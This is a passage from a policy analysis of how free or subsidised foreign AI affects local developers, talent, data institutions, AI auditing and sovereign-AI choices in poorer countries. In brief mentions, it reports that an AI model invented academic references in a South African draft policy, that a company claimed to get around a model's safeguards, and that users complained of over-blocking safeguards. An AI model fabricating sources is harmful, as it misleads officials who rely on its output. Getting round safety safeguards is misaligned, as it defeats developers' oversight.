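Small developers can fine-tune a foreign open-weight model on local text, which is cheaper than training one from scratch. AI Singapore, a government-funded program, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first version from scratch but built later versions on foreign open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat then used SEA-LION as the base for their own Indonesian-language model, Sahabat-AI.

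Whether free foreign models crowded out local capacity in Singapore depends on which capacity one counts. Engineers there stopped doing the difficult work of training a model from scratch, but they could then offer a much better model for the same money, and two companies in a poorer country built on it. Singapore is rich, though, and its government would probably have paid for some kind of regional model anyway.

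Latam-GPT is a similar project in a region with less money. Chile's national AI center leads it with some funding from a regional development bank, and the model is built on Llama. The center meant it as a shared resource for Latin American developers and public bodies, not as a competitor to ChatGPT.

Free chatbots could weaken the case for funding SEA-LION and Latam-GPT, even though neither depends on sales. A finance minister who uses ChatGPT in Spanish every day may well question the need for a Latin American model.

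Sarvam trains its own models from scratch, but it also hosts open-weight models on servers in India. A company can earn money from hosting a model it didn't pay to train. If foreign open-weight models keep improving, local firms may put more of their effort into hosting and adapting them and less into developing new models.

### The language advantage

The best argument for training a model from scratch is that it may handle local languages better. Gaurav Nayyar, a co-author of the World Bank's 2026 report, said that models trained from scratch on local languages and dialects were "performing better than some of the other models" in those languages. Fitzgerald quotes him in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* and cites the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models as an example.

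This finding is weaker than it may sound, because a model can do better than some others and still do worse than the best one, or than an open-weight model fine-tuned on the same local text. The Emirates are also far richer than most countries that would like to copy them. A developer also needs its advantage to last long enough to repay the cost of training.

The giveaways may shorten that time. Analysts told Outlook Business that the American companies wanted Indian users partly for their data, which would help them train their models in regional languages and on local habits. An investor told Inc42 that OpenAI was studying how Indians use its product so that it could build features for them. If so, a student who asks ChatGPT questions in Tamil for a free year is helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses that a local Tamil model was going to address. A local developer can't easily match this, because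 it has fewer users to learn from. Its best protection is probably data that people don't type into chatbots, such as Gnani's call-center recordings.

### How to find out

The figures for Sarvam, Krutrim and the sector don't measure crowding out, because they don't include an estimate of how local developers would have done without the foreign offers. But the way the companies rolled out those offers makes a better test possible.

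From July 17 to October 30, 2025, Airtel customers could get Perplexity Pro for free, while Jio customers had no such offer. Suppose that in June, 4 in every 1,000 customers on each network used an Indian AI app, and that by October the figure was 5 on Airtel and 7 on Jio. Indian apps would have grown on both networks, but the offer would have left them with 2 fewer users per 1,000 Airtel customers, or 720,000 fewer in all. The comparison would be imperfect because Airtel's customers may be better off and many Indians have a SIM card from each company. It would also measure only the effect of the better free plan, since everybody could already use the basic chatbots.

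Google's offer allows a second test because it began with Jio customers aged 18 to 25. People aged 25 and 26 are much alike, so if their use of Indian apps differed while only the 25-year-olds had the offer, that would be good evidence of its effect.

For sales to businesses, a researcher would want to know who bid on each contract, at what price, and whose model the winning product ran on. A list of lost bids would show whether Indian developers lose to free foreign models, to paid ones, or to other Indian companies that build on open-weight models. Only losses to other Indian companies leave most of the work in India. It would also help to know when foreign speech tools became good enough to use in each language, and whether Indian companies then launched fewer products for it.

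Airtel and Jio could probably supply the figures for the first test, since they can see much of which apps their customers use. But they have contracts with companies that the results might embarrass, so someone would have to require them to share the data. TRAI, India's telecom regulator, could ask for totals that don't identify individual customers.

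## Does subsidized AI build or drain local talent and data institutions?

If free foreign AI puts a local developer out of business, its engineers can still start another company or work for a bank, and a university can use the developer's recordings to build a speech tool. If the engineers emigrate and a foreign company buys the recordings, the country loses much more, because the talent and data leave too. The comparison between Airtel and Jio customers could show what happened to Indian apps, but not to the people who made them.

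### Where AI researchers are going

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks AI migration using a data firm's list of people who have published AI research, datasets or models. India had 50,460 of them in 2025, more than any other country in the data except the United States. It also had the largest net outflow, 16.9, which ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reported as a brain drain. The figure is a 12-month rolling average, so it seems to mean about 17 people a month, or 200 a year, which is 0.4 percent of India's total.

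A net figure can hide larger movements in both directions, and losing 200 people matters more if they are the country's best. Still, India seems to be adding AI workers much faster than it loses them. According to Stanford HAI, AI workers' share of Indian LinkedIn members rose by 120 percent between 2019 and 2025.

India's outflow has also shrunk recently, mostly because of changes in the United States. The average net inflow of AI researchers to the US fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. International moves by researchers with PhDs, not only those in AI, fell 19 percent, according to the consulting firm BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026). American companies began giving away chatbot subscriptions in India in 2025, so a researcher could easily credit the giveaways with keeping Indian engineers at home when the main cause was that fewer could move to the US.

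Stanford HAI's figures on AI researchers don't cover any African country. For Africa, the closest substitute is Liu and Khurana's analysis of LinkedIn data in *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI*. In 2022, three to four times as many skilled digital workers left Nigeria and Bangladesh as arrived. The ratio was between two and three for India, Morocco, Pakistan and South Africa. These figures cover digital workers in general, not just AI researchers, and it is hard to judge the size of the loss from a ratio. If 400 people leave and 100 arrive, the ratio is four whether the country has 3,000 such workers or 300,000.

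GSMA, the mobile operators' association, commissioned a study of AI workers in 48 African countries. GSMA's *The Africa AI Language Model Project* warns that emigration to Europe and the Gulf is "hollowing out senior expertise." In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates gained 4.4 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, second only to Luxembourg.

These figures, like all migration data, don't include engineers who stay in their country and work remotely for foreign companies. When an engineer in Nairobi leaves a Kenyan firm for a remote job with an American company, the firm loses her just as it would if she emigrated. Kenya is still better off than if she had left, because she pays rent and perhaps taxes there. Foreign AI companies may hire from the small pool of local engineers more often this way than through emigration.

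### When the teachers leave

When AI experts leave, the loss can extend to the students they would have taught. In the United States and Canada, technology companies have hired many AI professors away from universities. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the University of Rochester studied the effect on students, using data on 363 AI entrepreneurs and 177 AI start-ups. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes their finding that the departures reduced the number and quality of companies students later founded. The effect was strongest at the top ten universities and for start-ups in deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

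Gofman and Jin did not measure what the professors achieved in their new jobs, so the net effect on the American economy could still be positive. A poor country is less likely to recover the loss, because the company that hires its professor is usually abroad. Its universities may also have only one or two people who can supervise a doctorate in machine learning. A North American university can recruit a replacement, but a university in Kampala may have to wait for one of its own students to finish a degree.

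Nobody records the start-ups that a lecturer's students would otherwise have founded, so this loss is as easy to miss as the school closures in the Ugandan villages.

### Training people who may leave

Foreign companies also pay to train AI workers. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of graduate centers, launched the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) in 2018 with money from Google and Facebook. AMMI's founder, Moustapha Cissé, also led Google's AI center in Ghana, according to AIMS Senegal's *African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)*. The one-year course is free for students and has run in Rwanda, Ghana and Senegal. A cohort of 39 started in Senegal in January 2021.

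Close to 200 people had graduated from the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) by August 2021, according to AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence* (2021). AMMI has reported on its website that it accepts 6 percent of applicants, that 91 percent of students graduate, and that its alumni have mentored 669 other students. Those statistics don't include how many graduates work or teach in Africa or have started companies, which one would need to know to judge whether the course has built local capacity.

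The nearest available figure is for the whole AIMS network. Its chief scientific officer told Physics Today that about 30 percent of its graduates leave Africa for further study (*More Africans are pursuing STEM graduate studies in the US*). That figure covers mathematicians of all kinds, leaves out those who emigrate for a job, and doesn't show how many of the students return.

Even a good figure for emigration would need to be compared with what would have happened without the training. Suppose a course trains 40 people a year and 12 of them leave for good. Without it, 10 of the 40 would have gone abroad for a similar degree, and 2 of those would have returned. The course raises permanent emigration from 8 people to 12, which would look harmful on its own, but it also raises the number of trained people at home from 2 to 28. The continent would gain trained people unless at least 95 percent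 of the course's graduates left.

That calculation counts everyone equally. The loss is larger if the 12 who leave are the ones who would have taught the next cohort, as with the professors. But the mentoring suggests some graduates pass on what they learned, and they can do that from abroad.

Google and Facebook hire AI researchers, so they gain from a larger pool. Local firms gain too, without paying for the training. Unlike a free chatbot, a subsidized course adds to the supply of researchers local firms need and doesn't compete with anything they sell.

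Jobs for trained people may be scarcer than courses. An essay from the University of Cape Town warns that training can build "capacity in the abstract and dependency in practice." It proposes shared appointments in which an academic spends part of each year at a foreign laboratory but keeps her main job, doctoral students and grants in Africa. At least half of the research money would also stay there. GSMA similarly wants to reconnect a quarter of African AI professionals abroad by 2035. Both proposals are meant to keep supervision and budgets at home without stopping people from moving, which would address much of the concern about losing teachers.

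### Does easy access to AI weaken learning?

Free AI might also affect how many skilled people a country produces. The World Bank notes in its 2026 report that most experiments on this are small and short. The largest study so far follows students for much longer, and its results are alarming.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, where income per person is just under $6,000 a year. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI. By then about 80 percent had used it, up from almost none in 2022. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of exam and homework results.

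The researchers compared the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% |
| Time spent per homework assignment | −30% |
| Monthly closed-book exams, within six months | −20% |
| College entrance exam, after about two years | −18% |
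| High school entrance exam, after about two years | −24% |

About 81 percent of users finished homework faster than even the fastest non-users, scored well on it, and did badly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that these students had the chatbot do their homework. Exam losses were small for users who spent as long on homework as non-users. The World Bank reports a much smaller loss on the entrance exams, 5 to 7 percent, probably because its estimate covers all students who had ever used AI, while the larger figures are for students who had used it for about two years or more.

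The method assumes that users' scores would have moved in parallel with non-users' scores if they had not used AI, which might not be true. A 15-year-old who loses interest in school may start copying answers from a chatbot the same month, and his exam results would have fallen anyway. He would also finish his homework unusually fast, so the pattern the researchers found among fast finishers fits this explanation as well as theirs.

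The size of the effect is another reason for some caution. It is about 0.7 standard deviations of scores within a single subject, enough to move an average student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 76th place, and few things in education have effects that large. But a randomized experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high school students, which doesn't have the same weakness, also found that a chatbot that gave answers improved practice scores but lowered exam scores by 17 percent.

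The Chinese students chose their own AI tools, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and no donor supplied them, so the study isn't evidence about what a donor's program would do. It is more relevant to subsidies like Google's free Gemini plan for Indian students, which offers a general-purpose chatbot that a teenager uses without a teacher, much like Doubao. It is less relevant when a donor pays for a reading tutor, because the donor can choose one that gives hints instead of answers. The World Bank cites a 2026 study in which a chatbot with such limits produced substantial gains, especially among disadvantaged students.

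Even ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports on a trial in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic under supervision, some of them with an off-the-shelf chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they then took without it, and the gain lasted at least a week. These students had set aside time to learn and could not save time by copying. In China, the estimated exam loss for students with five months of use also fell, from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025, perhaps because teachers and students were adapting.

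Cheap AI could weaken training at work too. The World Bank cites evidence that AI has reduced demand for entry-level workers in American software and services. Suppose a local firm used to hire three graduates a year, who each needed a year of writing routine code to become useful. If a free model now writes that code, the firm saves three salaries, and in five years the country has fewer senior engineers. The firm has little reason to prevent this, because many of those graduates would have left for other employers. Poor countries may have some time to prepare, since they are adopting AI more slowly.

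### What a data institution does

A country's data institutions include its statistics office, parts of its universities and health ministry, and sometimes a charity or company. Suppose the health ministry wants to know which chatbot best understands rural patients. It has to record conversations in clinics, with the patients' consent, and ask doctors to write down the right response to each. It also has to license the recordings, deciding who may use them, for what purpose and at what price. For example, it might let the national university use them for free and charge a foreign company.

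Protecting the data means removing names, storing the originals safely, and refusing requests that could let an insurer work out who has HIV. The ministry also has to keep the data up to date, because answers that were correct last year become dangerous when a new malaria drug replaces an old one.

Finally, the ministry has to test models on the data. It should keep some of the conversations secret for this, because developers can train a model on anything public. A model trained on the test conversations will score well without being any better with patients.

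None of this needs to cost much compared with training a model. If two doctors each spend 15 minutes on each of 2,000 conversations, the work takes 1,000 hours, or $20,000 at $20 an hour. Replacing a fifth of the conversations annually would cost another $4,000 a year. It is harder to find people with the right skills and pay them every year, including years when no donor is interested.

### Speech recordings that African universities own

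Google paid for WAXAL, one of the larger recent efforts to collect African data, and released it in early 2026. The dataset has about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech for training speech recognition software, according to Tech Africa News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026). It also has about 20 hours of studio recordings for training software that speaks. WAXAL covers 21 languages, so an equal split would give each about 60 hours of transcribed speech.

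Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan organization, led most of the data collection. Google's experts advised on methods, according to Google Research's *WAXAL*. Google says in *Introducing WAXAL* that the partners keep ownership of the data they collected.

Because the universities kept ownership of WAXAL, Makerere can record more speakers and release a better version, or sell a specialized one, without asking Google. But WAXAL is open to everyone, so the universities can't stop foreign competitors from using it or charge them for it. A local company that hoped to sell speech recognition in Luganda, a Ugandan language, now has free training data, and so does every large developer abroad. The company may still gain, since it could hardly have afforded to collect the recordings itself, but it loses some of the advantage it would have had as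 the only company with good recordings.

The skills the universities gained may matter more than the data. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, a senior lecturer at Makerere, said that WAXAL had "strengthened our local research capacity" and led to new projects by students and staff, according to TechTrendsKE's *Google and African Partners Launch WAXAL to Map 21 Languages*. She was speaking for a project partner, so her praise is to be expected. A good test would be whether Makerere runs its next data collection with its own staff and another funder's money.

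In *'Not Even a Producer of Data'*, Whitehead (2026) reports that the researcher Yves Kokou argues African countries shouldn't settle for using AI or even for producing data for it. WAXAL alone doesn't meet that standard, though it is hard to see how a Ugandan speech company could start without something like it.

### Anthropic and the Gates Foundation

A much larger program combines data, tests and free use of a model. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a four-year, $200 million partnership that provides grants, usage credits for Claude and technical support for work on health, education and economic mobility. The largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries, though some projects are in the United States. Anthropic provides the credits and engineers, but it did not say how much of the $200 million each side would contribute or how much of it is cash.

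The split between cash and credits matters for local capacity. A ministry can use a $1 million grant to pay 50 people $20,000 each to collect and check data, but it can't pay anyone with $1 million in credits. Those credits also probably cost Anthropic less than $1 million to provide, since commercial services are normally priced above their running costs. If half of the $200 million were credits, the partnership could hire at most half as many people as it could if the full amount were cash.

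Anthropic promises several resources that anyone could use, even without Claude. In health, it plans tests to show researchers and governments how well AI systems handle medical tasks. In education, the partners will publish tests and datasets for mathematics tutoring, college advising and curriculum design, with the first due by the end of 2026. In farming, Anthropic will collect data on local crops and build tests of agricultural advice. It will also improve Claude's knowledge of agriculture.

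The partnership will also produce tools that depend on Claude, including apps to teach basic reading and arithmetic in India and sub-Saharan Africa, and software that lets Claude read health data from other systems. Anthropic and the foundation will work with health ministries on using data to place staff, manage supplies and spot outbreaks.

African universities ran most of WAXAL's data collection and own the result. Anthropic says it will build this partnership's tests and datasets with the foundation and other partners and release them publicly, but its announcement did not name a local institution that would own them or update them after the four years. Anthropic may still choose one. Without updates, even public crop data will be of little use once a new pest arrives.

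Having a company write the test for its own product is also a problem. Anthropic's engineers could write an excellent and fair test of medical advice, but they would probably start from the tasks they know Claude can do, in the languages they can check. A nurse in one of the ministry's rural clinics might start with a different question, such as whether the model understands the local phrase for chest pain.

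### When a donor stops paying for the data

A country can gain a lot from data that a foreign donor pays for, as the Demographic and Health Surveys show. The US Agency for International Development began funding them in 1984, and US funding ended in 2025. The surveys produced comparable figures on topics such as child deaths and vaccination for about ninety countries, many of which had little other data as reliable.

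A statistics office in that position can ask its own treasury for the money, look for another donor, run a smaller survey or skip a round. Suppose a survey of 20,000 households costs $5 million, of which the donor paid $4 million. With the remaining $1 million, the office might reach 4,000 households. That would more than double the margin of error, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The national figure might still be precise enough to use, but figures for individual provinces, which the health ministry uses to decide where to send vaccines, might not. If the office skips the round, it can't collect that year's data later.

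The office needs only money to do the work by itself if its own staff drew the sample, trained the interviewers and processed the answers, but if foreign contractors did those jobs, it also needs people, who take years to train. The number of national offices that go on to run a comparable survey without American help would be a good measure of how much capacity four decades of funding built.

None of this means that the surveys were a mistake. Without them, many of those countries would have had four decades of guesswork.

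AI tests can also lose their funding, and they go out of date sooner than surveys. A 2023 survey is still a usable guide to child health in 2026, but a test set not updated since 2023 may contain outdated treatment advice, and developers may already have trained on it.

### Who checks whether the AI works

Poor countries may need the ability to test AI more than any other part of local capacity, because even a country that builds no models has to choose among models that others built. GSMA found that Africa has relatively many people working on language AI and too few who can evaluate AI or keep it running. The World Bank reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

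In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (July 2026), Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

An unpublished audit shows how a model's errors can go unnoticed despite a high accuracy score. A Latin American government used the model to rate 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The model's developers reported 0.94 on a common accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect. But the model predicted whether the authorities would separate a child from the family, which happened to about 3 in 1,000 children, and the measure overstates performance when an event is that rare. At the threshold officials used, the model missed 27 percent of the children who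 were separated.

The model's false alarms are just as bad. About 11,700 of the 3.9 million children, or 3 in 1,000, would be separated from their families. The model would find 8,500 of them, but it would flag 195,000 children, the top 5 percent of scores, to do so. More than 95 percent of those flagged would never have been separated. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had excluded that age group from its training data. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and nobody ever released it.

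A development bank published an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system. The audit found that the system's warnings about patients aged 18 to 39 were right 68 percent of the time for men and 39 percent for women. The system also tended to underestimate the risk for younger women. A foreign test would be unlikely to catch either problem, because both concern how the system behaves with particular patients in a particular hospital.

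Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that assessment lags because nobody with power over these systems has to pay for it. In their view, skilled people would follow if the work existed. Governments mostly don't require audits, and the new national AI safety institutes focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks rather than systems already scoring children. That leaves development banks and foundations, but as far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, these don't make independent evaluation a condition of funding.

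This conclusion comes from employees of Eticas, which sells audits and so has an interest in it, and much of the evidence comes from the company's own projects. GSMA's finding suggests that a shortage of people is also an obstacle. If every donor required an audit next year, most of the contracts would probably go to firms in rich countries, since Britain alone had 524 companies selling AI testing and related services in 2024. The paper acknowledges this danger and argues that the regions where the systems run should have the capacity to evaluate them.

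Requirements don't work by themselves either. New York City requires employers to publish audits of hiring software, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered did so. Compliance with rules requiring scientists to make publicly funded papers free to read rose above 80 percent once funders tied grant payments to it. A foundation can enforce its requirements more easily than a city inspector can because it can withhold next year's money.

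Galdon Clavell and Magaard apply this to the Anthropic and Gates Foundation partnership. They welcome its ambition and its planned public datasets. But they worry that a generation of health, education and farming services will depend on one company's model, that the same company's tests will be used to evaluate those services, and that nobody knows what happens when the subsidy fades. They propose that such partnerships have the systems they fund evaluated independently and spend money on open tests and data that work with any model and will outlast any single supplier.

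The second choice would help the local firm as well as the patients. If the ministry had its 2,000 clinic conversations, it could test Claude, Alibaba's Qwen and the local firm's model on them for little more than the cost of generating the answers. The local model might get more medical questions wrong overall but do better on descriptions of pain, and the ministry would know by how much. Without such a test, an unknown local supplier cannot prove it deserves a contract, even for the task it does best.

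For an open test to be fair, the ministry would have to publish the method and some of the examples while keeping the rest secret, which requires a local institution that people trust to hold them. The test also needs local people who can run it, and some countries already have them. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used only the published methodology of a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta to find flaws in it. Since 2021, a university group in Chile called GobLab has assessed more than a dozen of the government's models. A foundation could pay such a group to test the donated model against its rivals twice a year and publish the scores.

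## How costly is dependence, and how costly is avoiding it?

A good test can help the health ministry choose a model this year, but if the local firm has closed, the ministry also has to consider that the foreign supplier may later raise its price or stop supplying the model. The model may also suit the country badly, with nobody there able to change it.

### The price of a given ability

Developers charge businesses by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied 318 models and found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. In the cheapest tier, prices halved about every 1.1 years. If that continues, a ministry that gets a model from this tier free for three years would then pay about 15 percent of today's price for a newer, probably better model in the same tier.

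Prices for the most advanced models have not fallen steadily. Many of these models now reason at length before answering, and Du found that such models cost 31.5 times as much as others on average. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's review of price lists, found that flagship prices fell for a while and then rose. A ministry that always wants the best model therefore can't count on paying less over time.

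But the nurses may not need the best model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that new abilities are expensive at first but then quickly become cheaper. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last. If today's model answers questions about malaria well enough, an equally good one should cost less next year.

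Competition also makes dependence less costly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Foreign rivals can therefore hold prices down even where no local developer is left, as long as the ministry can switch between them.

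But competition doesn't protect buyers when costs rise for every supplier at once. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price paid per token fell 39 percent in a month, while the cost of renting AI chips rose. Some of that fall may come from buyers moving to cheaper models. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported the same pattern all year. Unless each chip now produces far more tokens, suppliers are earning less per chip and may eventually all raise prices together.

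Subscriptions look more exposed to subsidy cuts than sales by the token. A $200 ChatGPT subscription, used to the full, could provide as much as $14,000 worth of use at OpenAI's token prices, according to *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026). Token prices probably include a markup, and few subscribers use that much, so OpenAI's loss is smaller than this gap. Still, a company could easily lower a plan's usage limits without changing its price.

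In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that the leading developers are financially fragile because their borrowing has far outpaced their earnings. They expect that a failing developer would find a buyer, who could then change its prices. For now, investors are still funding these developers, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026.

### Nineteen days in June

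On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on June 30, and users regained access the next day (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

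This was the first time the United States had used export controls to block access to a running model rather than to chips or copies of a model. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, usually with no right to compensation, and that allies were not exempt at first. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. So any country that relies on the newest American models has to treat a sudden cutoff as a real possibility.

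The order did limited damage because Anthropic's other models kept working, so a ministry that relied on one of the cheaper ones to run its clinics would not have lost access. Indian technology leaders called the order a wake-up call, but *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported no direct effect on Indian users at that point.

Suppose the ministry had relied on Fable, and that the model provided care worth $10 million a year more than the alternative. Nineteen days without it would have cost about $500,000 if nurses could go back to working as they had before. The loss would be far larger if the ministry had thrown out its paper guidelines and closed its telephone advice line.

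A supplier could also ration access without ending it. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* compares this risk to oil exporters cutting production. Running a model takes chips that the supplier may want for training or for customers at home, and a country can't stockpile the model's answers. The rising cost of chips makes rationing more likely.

The US chip rule of November 19, 2026 may make it harder for some governments to run AI on their own servers. It requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia and four other countries, but exporters only have to report shipments to exempt American recipients, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Servers for a ministry in Jakarta therefore need a license, while those for an exempt American cloud company in the same city do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency,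 says the rule is meant to stop restricted countries from using American chips through data centers elsewhere (BIS, 2026). In these five countries, though, it also makes renting American AI easier than running one's own.

The same rule relaxed other controls by formally ending most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped the computing power that most countries could import and restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

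### When the product doesn't fit

A model can remain cheap and available and still serve a country badly. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 told users that South Korea and Japan dispute the ownership of Dokdo, islands held by South Korea. That helped prompt Korean efforts to build national models. A government agency could correct this answer by adding an instruction, but poor performance in the national language is much harder to fix from outside, and a supplier has little reason to fix it for a small market.

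The supplier can also change the product without asking. Fable returned in July with tighter safeguards, although many users had already complained that the old ones blocked too much. Leicht notes that AI companies still experiment with which models they offer, so a ministry that has spent six months checking one version could lose access to it.

The costs of poor fit are rarely recorded, partly because few people have audited AI systems in poorer countries. One embarrassing case came to light in South Africa in April 2026, when the government published a draft AI policy that officials had written with the help of AI. According to *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026), journalists and commentators found that the model had invented some of the academic references. A South African model might well have done the same, so the department needed someone to check the references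 whichever model it used.

For a poor country using ordinary models, bad fit could easily do more harm than price increases or loss of access. Bad fit does a little harm every day, while prices have mostly fallen and the June cutoff affected only the most advanced models.

### Is sovereign AI a development trap?

In its 2026 report, the World Bank warns that pursuing sovereign AI could become a development trap. The Bank accepts that national models, chip factories and data centers make sense if a government wants only to reduce dependence. But it argues that these policies often fail to achieve their aim, commit governments to expensive projects, and give up economies of scale.

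The first claim has good support. A government can require data to stay in the country, but the cloud company storing it may still be subject to foreign law. It can build a data center and still have to buy the chips abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70 percent of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner, usually American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

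This shows that complete self-sufficiency is out of reach, but a government may have the more modest aim of gaining time to find another supplier. Depending on foreign chips instead of a foreign service gives it that time. The June order took effect the same evening, whereas if Washington refused to sell the ministry any more chips, its existing servers could keep answering nurses' questions for years, as long as somebody could repair them.

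The World Bank's second claim rests mainly on data centers. Residents have opposed them in Brazil, Mexico and the Malaysian state of Johor. A company can move a blocked project to another country, but a government that has promised a national data center has to bear the cost of delay. This argument is strong for large data centers but weak for a speech model or a set of medical test questions, which need no land and little power.

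Leicht offers a better reason to worry about smaller projects. Suppose a government puts $200 million into a national AI company. The company reports good progress and admitting failure would be embarrassing, so the government waits another year before looking for alternatives. Meanwhile, it may tell public offices to use the company's weaker product. Brazil's computer buyers paid for a similar policy for years.

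The scale argument is stronger for models that cost more to train. Suppose 20 countries each need 100 million answers a year. If each trains its own modest model for $2 million, training adds 2 cents to the cost of an answer over one year. If they share one model, it adds a tenth of a cent. With a frontier model that costs $1 billion, training adds $10 an answer if each country builds alone and 50 cents if they share. Building a separate frontier model for each country would be prohibitively expensive. Separate small models might be worth the extra 1.9 cents an answer if they fit each country's needs better.

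The World Bank also warns of a "fragmentation doom loop," in which each country pays more as more countries build separately. It gives no estimate of this effect, and a small country could hardly start such a loop. If a country with 0.1 percent of world demand leaves a shared market, the training cost per answer rises by about 0.1 percent for everyone else. The United States, China or the European Union could do much more damage by splitting the market, and small countries would suffer whatever they did themselves.

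### The case for building at home

The best arguments for building at home don't depend on matching the leading American models. One, from Athey and Scott Morton, is that a country without its own producers has fewer alternatives when a foreign supplier raises its price. Even a local model that few people use limits what a foreign supplier can charge. In the earlier example, keeping a local firm going for three years cost about $11 million, while the later price rise cost users $60 million a year. But a free open-weight model that several companies offer to host could limit the price just as well, at less cost to the government.

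Raghavan, of the Indian developer Sarvam, argues that models improve through use, and a government can't quickly buy that experience after losing access to foreign AI. Local engineers could gain some of it by adapting foreign open-weight models, but they would learn less about the early stages of training, when developers choose a model's data and decide how well it will handle a neglected language.

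Some African critics are more concerned with who makes the decisions. Geci Karuri-Sebina of the University of the Witwatersrand argues that African leaders are sleepwalking into technological subjugation. Moloto reports her estimate that foreign vendors supply 80 to 90 percent of Africa's cloud services. That figure covers cloud services in general and doesn't show how hard the foreign services would be to replace. But a government with no domestic supplier and little expertise will struggle to refuse a bad contract.

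Yew and colleagues add that foreign companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models. They compare this to the concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil was already in the ground, while AI companies bring the technology with them. Like the World Bank, Yew and colleagues think that buying a data center labeled "sovereign" may give a country very little control, and they want governments to measure how much technology such deals transfer.

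The history of satellite navigation also suggests that governments won't simply trust a foreign supplier. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Poor countries couldn't afford to, so the cost of the forms of control available to them matters. The table gives Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates of that cost for a country starting with little capacity.

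| What the country pays for | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Foreign developers' neglect of local needs |
| Domestic servers that run models for essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign service |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use AI |
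| Legal control of data and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |

Training a single frontier model, by comparison, may cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and the model would soon be out of date. The estimates for testing and staff cover a whole national program, and one set of clinic conversations would cost far less.

Wayan Vota, who writes about technology in development, thinks even national programs of this kind can distract governments from more useful work. In *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (2025), he guesses that 10 percent of uses, such as military ones, need domestic control. He says Intelehealth, a telemedicine platform he has worked on, halved the time to diagnosis with global models adapted to local conditions. That is a good reason to use foreign models in health care, but a sudden cutoff there could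 be very harmful, and Vota counts health care among the 90 percent of uses that need no domestic control.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

The value of open-weight models as a fallback depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

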